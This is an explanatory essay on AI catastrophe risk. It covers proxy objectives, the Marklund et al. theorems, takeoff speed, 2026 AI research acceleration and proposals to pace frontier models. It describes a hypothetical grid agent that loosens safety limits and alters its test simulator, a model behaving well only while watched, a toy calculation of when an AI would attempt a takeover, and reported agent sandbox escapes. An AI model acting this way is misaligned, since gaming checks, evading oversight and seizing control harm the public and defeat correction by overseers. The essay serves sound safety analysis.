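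Developers could create an unfriendly superintelligence just by building a system that can keep improving itself. Nobody would have to choose its goal, because almost any goal would lead to a bad outcome. Yudkowsky thought developers might stumble on such a system by trying out designs and combining the few that worked, without learning why they worked. They might also breed programs by artificial selection, or wait for faster computers to make crude methods succeed.

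Friendly AI needs the same ability as harmful AI, and several other things. Its makers have to find a goal worth pursuing, put it into the machine without distorting it, and make sure it survives while the machine rewrites its own program. Yudkowsky thought the hardest part was finding any way of specifying goals that didn't lead to disaster by default. He imagined an AI that is rewarded whenever its users press a button to show that they are pleased. It might fill the solar system with computer memory to store an ever larger reward total.

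His claim that more computing power would also make extinction easier without helping friendly AI at all now looks too strong. Larger language models understand people's requests much better than smaller ones do, and a machine that misunderstands people can hardly serve them well.

Self-improvement is a problem because errors in an AI's goals can build up. If a machine changes its own program a thousand times, and each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goal, the original goal has about a 37% chance of surviving. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI built without deep understanding would at first change itself haphazardly, so its values might drift. Later it would become skilled enough to improve itself without altering its values, which would make any earlier errors permanent. A similar problem arises if an AI builds a successor instead of rewriting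 itself.

Friendly AI seems to have more requirements than unfriendly AI, but this is weak evidence about which one people will build. Nearly every arrangement of an aeroplane's parts would be unable to fly, yet air travel is very safe because engineers do not arrange the parts at random. Catastrophes also have requirements. Sienicki and Sienicki pointed out that several barriers would usually have to fail before a catastrophe became permanent.

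Deciding what the right goal is would itself be difficult. Yudkowsky described a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands over box A has obeyed Fred without giving him what he wanted. Yudkowsky proposed that a friendly AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were, as far as our wishes would then agree. This avoids making today's moral opinions permanent, but the machine would have to predict the views of people who do not exist. Yudkowsky called the choice of goal a less urgent problem than learning how to give a machine any chosen goal.

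### Losing one value

In a later essay, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a goal that captured most of what people care about might not be good enough, because the loss of a single value could make the future almost worthless.

His main example is boredom, meaning our desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind that shared nearly every human value but lacked this one could work out which experience is best by its own standards, then replay it forever. This future would contain no suffering, and the experience might be wonderful, but there would be no new friendships, discoveries or jokes.

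Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy but not care whether those feelings are about anything real. It would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he was not sure such a mind was possible.

Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind need not get bored, even though exploring is useful, because a maximiser would explore only as long as it expected to find something better. Someone choosing a restaurant for the next ten thousand dinners should try many places, but a person with no taste for variety would then eat the same meal at the best one every night. Humans want some novelty for its own sake, and Yudkowsky saw this as a peculiarity of how we evolved.

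He said he would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to understand. But he argued that our wish for a varied and surprising future is itself a human value, so a machine without it would have no reason to bring such a future about.

The examples are persuasive about a mind that controls everything and pursues its values to the limit, but less so about a system with limited power or one that people can still correct. They also depend on moral views that not everyone shares, since someone who thinks only pleasure matters might be quite content with the endlessly repeated experience. And each example leaves out a value entirely, which could be much worse than having all the right values in slightly wrong proportions.

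### Leaving something out of the objective

Designers usually give an AI system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when the proxy omits some of the things that matter. In their model, people care about *L* features of the world, but the proxy includes only *J* of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one feature only by reducing another.

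They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four numbers, and because attention and screen space are limited, their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

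The table works through an example using their formulas and assumes that nothing can fall below zero.

| Situation | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Best possible mix | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| System maximises revenue and quality only | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| System counts all four, but gives diversity and well-being half weight | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 19.0 |

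At first the proxy works well. The system moves attention toward revenue and quality, which the site was short of, and the total rises from 18.8 toward 20. If the system keeps moving attention that way, the total falls below 18.8. Somebody who saw only the early results would conclude that the objective was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. They also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Then the result does not depend on which features the designers omit or how the system pursues the proxy.

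In the last row of the table, a system that counts every feature but gives two of them half their proper weight still achieves 95% of the best possible total. In this example, leaving a value out does far more damage than weighting it wrongly. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about missing values, but not the stronger idea that any small error in a machine's values would be fatal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. A system could leave unchanged every feature its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain on the proxy would be a real gain. This is hard to arrange because nobody has a full list of those features. Alternatively, people could keep updating the objective. In the example, they would tell the system to raise revenue and quality while those were scarce, then stop it once all four features reached 5.

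Updating the objective works in the model if the system does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and does not interfere with their efforts to redirect it. Good designers can try to meet the first two conditions, but a system with a reason to avoid correction might violate the third condition.

### When skill makes things worse

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to show when pursuing a flawed objective would end in catastrophe rather than disappointment, which most earlier work on flawed objectives had not tried to do. They studied consequentialist objectives, which score a system only on outcomes, regardless of how it achieves them. These objectives appeal to designers because they can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

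The true reward represents the designer's real preferences by giving every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. Because these preferences are too complicated to write down, the AI system uses a proxy reward instead. The designer might write the proxy by hand or train a neural network to predict which of two outcomes people would choose. The system learns how its environment works, then picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

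Marklund and colleagues compare two ways an AI system can act without knowing what its designer wants. In the first, the system also knows nothing about the world. An untrained robot whose joints move at random, for example, will probably fall over and lie there. It is useless, but it lacks the skill to do much harm, so it leaves the world roughly as it was.

The other is to pursue an arbitrary goal with great skill. Suppose a superintelligent robot is told to maximise the score that a random neural network gives to the images from its camera. It will rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest, and the result may look nothing like the world we know. Most possible outcomes have a true reward close to zero in this model, so a skilled agent with an arbitrary goal will probably end up with one of them. The present world has a much higher true reward, and clumsy behaviour leaves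 most of it intact.

A malicious system that tried to minimise the true reward could score far below zero. Marklund and colleagues define a "catastrophe" as a result below a safety threshold, which they set somewhere between the value of the outcome when a system skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal and the value of the world as it is. Their theorems are therefore about harm from indifferent systems rather than malicious ones.

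Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does now. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to write a change that its human colleagues accept. But a very capable agent could do serious damage if its reward depends on having few power cuts and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Both measurements look excellent, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

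This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way its designers did not want. Designers can forbid this trick once they have thought of it. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually rule out any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### How much would designers have to specify?

Their first theorem puts a number on this difficulty. It gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain if a very capable agent is to stay above the safety threshold. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The theorem can be written as

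bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*,

where *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the environments it might turn out to be in. The other quantity is

*D* = *V* log₂(*V* / *q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*) / (1 − *q*)),

where *V* is the safety threshold and *q* is a baseline. The baseline is the average true reward from skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that reward.

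With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001,

*D* = 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5005) ≈ 4 bits.

Selecting a safe outcome takes little information. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, selecting a safe one with certainty takes about ten bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can single out one item among 1,024. Selecting a safe one half the time takes about four bits.

The number grows because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the environment will allow. It is like writing a shopping list for a shop you have never visited. If each item has a one-in-a-million chance of being in stock, you need to list about a million acceptable items before you can expect the shop to have one.

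Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case of the theorem in much the same way. They divide all outcomes into 1/*p* groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. The designer cannot tell which group it will be, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in a large enough share of the groups. Each group requires about *D* bits, so the 1/*p* groups together require about *D*/*p*.

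If the attainability is one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits (about half a megabyte), which is roughly the text of a novel. If it is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 500 gigabytes, or a million novels. Designers could easily supply the first amount, but they would have no hope of collecting the second by asking people to compare outcomes.

Whether the theorem is alarming therefore depends almost entirely on attainability, which nobody has measured for a real system. The baseline matters much less, since making it a thousand times smaller raises *D* only from about 4 bits to about 9.

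Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts only information about what the designer wants, and one can often identify a safe outcome without describing it in full. *D* would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were about as rare as readable books among random strings of letters. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all imaginable sequences of computer logs, but most of those sequences are gibberish, so counting them is a poor way to count the possible futures of an electricity grid.

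### What the theorem leaves out

The most questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, an agent that learned that a blackout in January would be terrible could infer nothing about a blackout in February. But people and neural networks constantly generalise from one case to similar ones.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups that share the same true reward, and assume the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance of attaining any outcome in the most attainable group. They argue that generalising within groups may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

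This is reasonable for small groups of nearly identical outcomes, but not for broad ones. In most environments, a capable agent could probably bring about at least one future in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. If the attainability of the group of all such futures were 50%, the minimum would fall to about 8 bits. That would not prove that a short instruction was safe, since the agent would still have to understand the group as people do, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to think that safety was out of reach.

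The theorem also assumes that what is attainable is unrelated to what the designer wants. But people have spent centuries arranging the world so that things they like, such as clean water and working hospitals, are relatively easy to bring about. That gives an AI system a better starting point than a random set of outcomes would.

The agent in the theorem knows its environment and finds the best plan for its proxy. Real systems have imperfect knowledge and miss good plans. These limits may protect people for a while, but they become less reassuring as the systems improve. Most developers also stop training a model before they release it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly maximising a reward while people use it, and they leave open when it would behave as if it were.

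Finally, the designer in the theorem fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Real designers can watch what a system does and change the objective, and the system can ask what they prefer. Marklund and colleagues think continually learning preferences could greatly reduce how much designers have to specify at the start. This approach helps only while people can still notice and correct mistakes, which may depend on how quickly AI improves.

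### Why limited skill can be useful

A flawed proxy can still do some good if the agent does not pursue it too effectively. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law and prove it in their third theorem. They consider an agent that chooses its behaviour *P* to maximise

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀).

Here *P*₀ is harmless, uninformed behaviour, and KL measures how far *P* departs from it. The number *λ* sets how strongly the agent pursues the proxy. The agent behaves almost as if it knew nothing when *λ* is close to zero, and does whatever scores best when *λ* is very large, even if that behaviour is strange.

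According to the theorem, a proxy can contain very little information about the designer's wishes and still, at some value of *λ*, leave the designer better off than uninformed behaviour would. The only condition is that some uninformed behaviours sometimes turn out better than others, so that there is something to gain by choosing among them. On the electricity grid, an agent under light pressure might reduce outages by fixing ordinary bugs. Under heavier pressure, it might find that loosening the safety limits works better.

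Developers already use similar methods when they train language models with rewards. They often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, or stop the training early. The theorem supports this practice, but it proves only that a good setting exists, not how to find it, and the benefit there could be tiny. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep increasing the optimisation pressure.

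### Do language models learn human values from text?

The strongest objection to all these arguments is that developers do not pick an AI system's goals at random. Current language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about what people value.

Heylighen bases his version of this objection on how the models produce text, which is by choosing words that are likely to come next. Given the beginning "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is how people usually write about killing. Heylighen argues that values therefore shape each step of a model's answer. If someone asks a model to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, its answer will involve wire and machinery. It will not propose using human flesh as a raw material, even if that would work, because nothing in ordinary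 human reasoning leads there.

This seriously challenges the picture of a mind with an arbitrary goal. It also makes Marklund and colleagues' numbers less persuasive. Developers train leading models on trillions of words, or several terabytes of text, so 500 gigabytes no longer sounds impossible. Only a fraction of that text is informative about human preferences, but designers do not have to supply that fraction one comparison at a time.

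However, the most plausible continuation of a text may be horrifying, as when a model trained on novels and propaganda continues a murderer's confession or a dictator's speech. Developers also train models further by rewarding success at tasks, which favours whatever scores well, whether or not a human author would have written it. The more a system learns this way, the less its training on text supports Heylighen's argument.

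Heylighen does not consider the problem solved. He worries that a model might act unethically on behalf of a well-meaning user, for example by finding compromising information to blackmail a boss who is about to dismiss the user. He also worries that models strengthen people's delusions by flattering them. He expects better training and testing to make such failures rarer. But the blackmail example is hard to reconcile with his account of the paperclip factory. If a model might use blackmail to save someone's job, training on human text has not ruled out every harmful means to an innocent end.

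Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an optimistic argument in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply from the more pessimistic researcher Steven Byrnes. They argued partly that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers can choose everything the AI learns from, adjust its network directly and test it in huge numbers of situations.

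Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accepts that an AI will easily predict what people want. The worry is that it will care about something else, which matches human wishes during training but stops matching them once the AI's abilities or circumstances change. The standard comparison is with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares's sucralose example also uses. Biologists know that evolution favoured people who had many surviving children, but they still use contraception.

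The comparison between evolution and AI training leaves out a difference in timing. Carlsmith points out in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that evolution could not have made early humans care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness from text before developers start to shape their behaviour with rewards, so the rewards can build on concepts the models already have. Carlsmith thinks this makes human-like motives more likely, but accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

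Training may still strengthen the wrong concept. A model that has learned what "good for people" means has also learned what "likely to impress the person checking my work" means. If the checker misses an error in a report, the report gets full marks. Trying to impress the checker therefore earns slightly more reward than trying to do good work, and training favours whatever earns more reward. Better checking narrows the gap, but checking will become harder as systems begin to do work that people cannot easily judge.

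Learning from human text makes a goal as alien as maximizing paperclips much less likely than the early arguments suggested. A more realistic danger is a goal that resembles human values but omits or distorts something important. The danger depends on how much freedom the system has to act on that goal.

### Must the values be exactly right?

Carlsmith accepts that if a system pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme effectiveness, the result could be roughly worthless to people. He thinks developers should therefore avoid building such systems and aim instead for AI that follows instructions safely and refuses to seize power, even when doing so would help it get something it wants.

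Such a refusal is a rule about actions, like a person's unwillingness to steal. The system can follow it without having the right picture of an ideal future, and its reasons for refusing could be quite unlike a human's. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use, including on pictures unlike those it learned from. A system that follows instructions only has to avoid disaster in the situations it meets, while one that runs the whole future has to get nearly everything right.

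This also takes the system outside Marklund and colleagues' theorems, which cover only objectives that ignore how an outcome comes about. An objective that forbids changing the simulator would directly rule out one of the grid agent's tricks. But a system that also cares about long-term results has a reason to look for harmful actions that its rules do not quite forbid. For example, it might persuade an engineer to change the simulator.

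According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI that accepts correction would be a better aim for now than AI with perfect values, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. Carlsmith is more hopeful, particularly about systems that are useful for safety research without being vastly more capable than people. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems turning down chances to take power when their motives are strange. If developers have to depend on this, he wants them to stop as soon as possible.

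## Does a sudden jump in capability remove the chance to correct mistakes?

Most remedies for a flawed goal assume that people will notice the flaw and have time to fix it. Engineers rely on this too, as when a plane crash leads to a safer design. Some writers on AI risk argue that nobody would get that chance after the first failure of a system more capable than its makers.

### The one-chance argument

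In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the time before any system could defeat humanity and the time after. In the first period, a system with bad goals can do damage, but developers can still switch it off and retrain it, whereas in the second it can stop them. Everything developers know about controlling AI comes from the first period, and it has to work the first time they rely on it in the second.

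Tests on weaker systems may be a poor guide to stronger ones. A system that cannot write a working computer virus will pass any test of whether it would release one. A more capable system may recognise a test and behave well because it is being watched. The most important situation is one in which the system really could take over, and no test can safely reproduce it. Developers can therefore learn something from how a system behaves in tests, but not how it would behave with that opportunity.

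Engineers sometimes get things right the first time. The James Webb Space Telescope works about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, too far away for anyone to repair it, and NASA counted 344 places where a single fault could have ended the mission. It unfolded successfully in January 2022. Its engineers had tested the parts on the ground and understood the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a neural network's goals change as it becomes more capable.

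The argument is weaker if there is no sharp line between the two periods. If capability rises in small steps, a system slightly too weak to take over might try anyway and fail, and developers would learn a great deal from the failure about the next system. If capability jumps far enough at once, developers may never build such a system to learn from.

### Twenty systems in a row

Suppose developers build twenty systems, each more capable than the last. Each has a 2% chance of a failure that will be permanent unless somebody catches it in time. If nobody catches any of them, the chance of at least one permanent failure is

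1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If people catch nine in ten failures, the risk from each system falls to 0.2%, and the total becomes

1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 4%.

The lower figure depends on the assumption that people will be as good at catching the twentieth system's failures as the first's, which contradicts the one-chance argument. If they catch nine in ten failures among the first ten systems and none among the last ten, the total risk is about 20%. Catching every failure among the first ten would then barely reduce the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the last ten.

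Both calculations also treat the failures as independent. If 2% is instead the chance that the training method itself is unsound, all twenty systems will succeed or fail together, and the total risk stays at 2% even if nobody catches a failure.

The formula gives the same result whether the twenty systems take two years or forty, but speed affects how many failures people can catch. Suppose developers need nine months to find and fix a serious fault. If a new generation arrives once a year, they can keep the fault out of the next one. If a generation arrives every six months, the next one will already be in use with the same fault. AI tools might shorten the nine months, but they would do less to speed up a legislature that takes two years to pass a law.

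### Fast and slow takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the move from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano instead defined a takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the recent rate, so people who predict a "slow" takeoff may still expect enormous changes within a few years.

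*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. "Foom" is their word for AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help it make better tools. It keeps its main inventions to itself, uses them to invent more, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He then asked why anyone should find the same story more believable when it is about a small team of AI minds.

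Hanson's historical test was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build ever better tools for themselves. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

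Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did too little to help people improve the tools further. A mouse can save a programmer time but does not make the programmer smarter. If an AI redesigns the abilities it uses for design, each improvement can make the next one easier to find. He considered the evolution of human brains a better precedent for this than Engelbart's laboratory.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead of the others. A lead grows when past success makes future success easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when competitors copy one another or need one another's products. He thought leaks of information had kept any one group from dominating farming or industry, and he expected them to help prevent such dominance again.

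Hanson's account fits AI's progress so far fairly well. That progress took vast spending, several competing companies and many small improvements, rather than one team's sudden insight. But leading companies now have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, and they use AI to help build the next ones. This is closer to UberTool than anything Engelbart had, although these companies still sell their products and buy chips from others.

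### Why growth might stay gradual

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall thought many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular, because they assumed the machine already had the superhuman abilities that the takeoff was supposed to produce. He expected a young AI to do better by specialising in one kind of work and buying everything else it needs. A machine working alone would struggle to keep up with the rest of the world's improvements in chips and software.

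Ramez Naam, a technology writer, pointed out that organisations cleverer than any individual already improve the tools we use to think. The chipmaker Intel uses tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors, and this has produced decades of steady progress. Naam also argued that making a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard.

An AI's self-improvement can level off or accelerate, depending on how large each gain is relative to the last. Suppose an AI improves itself by 10 points, and each improvement makes possible another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 50. If *r* is 1.2, the total reaches about 260 points after ten rounds and keeps growing. Predicting which will happen therefore requires evidence about *r*.

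The philosopher Max More raised a different obstacle, which is that even a superintelligence would need to work through slow human organisations to change the physical world, so the old rules would not disappear overnight. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would transform industry in a week. Dependence on human organisations gives less protection against a machine that can already persuade people, write software and run experiments, because a company may be eager to help it.

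Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the point about slow organisations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cited a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

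They also apply this to the paperclip maximiser. They argue that a system will have to prove itself on smaller jobs before anyone puts it in charge of something important, and that one that takes instructions absurdly literally will fail at those jobs. This is a strong reply to stories in which a machine misunderstands its orders, but it is weaker against a system that understands its orders perfectly and has a different goal, because that system could do the small jobs well.

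AI companies' revenue shows less sign of slow adoption. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Revenue can grow this quickly before most customers have reorganised their work, so Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that this reorganisation will be slow. But the barriers they describe are lowest inside AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it.

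### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They relied partly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

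The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*).

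METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. The tasks also tend to have clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration that began around the release of reasoning models in 2024. It warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

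Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves because developers use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half the growth. To double the total while computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, since

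½ + 3 × ½ = 2.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Because researchers find the easiest improvements first, Cotra suggests that the labour boost at Anthropic may now be about tenfold. Staff there informally estimate about twelvefold.

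These figures partly support Naam, because a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled the pace. But his objection may not be enough, because AI provides most of the extra labour and can keep providing more. Suppose the pace doubles each time models gain what used to be two years' worth of progress. At twice the old pace, the first such gain takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three months. All these gains, however many, would fit within two years. If the pace instead stays at twice the old rate, there is no explosion.

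Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation with compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, but a shortage of chips or increasingly difficult problems could still slow progress. The faster pace has also lasted only a year, which is a short record for predicting an explosion in capability.

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause of the increase. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic first said it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on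 its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### Can companies limit the pace?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

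perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which developers try to reduce in pretraining, the first stage of training.

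On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, arguing in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that these would help people stay in charge. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

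Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but saw problems with capping it: loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it, and a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

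OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. Pretraining has since begun to improve again. Companies also divide text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

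A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download and found that capability rose about half as fast among those with the same perplexity as among the best of them overall. If the leading private models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

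Perplexity can fall smoothly while a dangerous ability appears without warning. Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on its scale. A limit would therefore work better if companies also tested what a model can do and whether people can still monitor it.

On 30 November, Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, and that the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

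Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström wants the driver to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add only twelve weeks. Two weeks may be enough to run some tests on a new model, but probably not to repair a serious fault in how the company trains its models. Amodei calls the wait a small first step.

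### Would a gradual rise be enough?

A steady rise in capability can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a system values cooperating with people at 0.6, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If that chance starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each generation, the first twelve generations will cooperate and the thirteenth will attempt a takeover. Developers who judged the systems only by their behaviour would be reassured by the first twelve and have no warning of the attempt.

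Real systems are unlikely to be so consistent or to judge their chances so accurately. Some would probably try too early, and others might reveal their plans in their written reasoning. With gradual progress, developers can also use one system to monitor another that is only slightly stronger. These are advantages over a sudden jump, as long as the monitoring systems do not share the faults of the systems they monitor.

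Gradual progress offers less protection against harm that is itself gradual, such as the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because no single failure would prompt people to stop.

### Do warnings lead to correction?

People sometimes learn the wrong lesson from a warning. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets after several earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Some engineers argued against launching *Challenger* on an unusually cold morning, but managers overruled them. NASA redesigned the joints only after the accident had killed seven people, during a grounding that lasted more than two and a half years.

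Warnings about the pace of AI have also been easy to miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Almost four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress.

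Companies do sometimes respond to incidents. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other computers. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is one reason it wants rules that also apply to its rivals. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, and any changes the company made afterward did not prevent the September escape.

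## Would a system in control leave people alive anyway?

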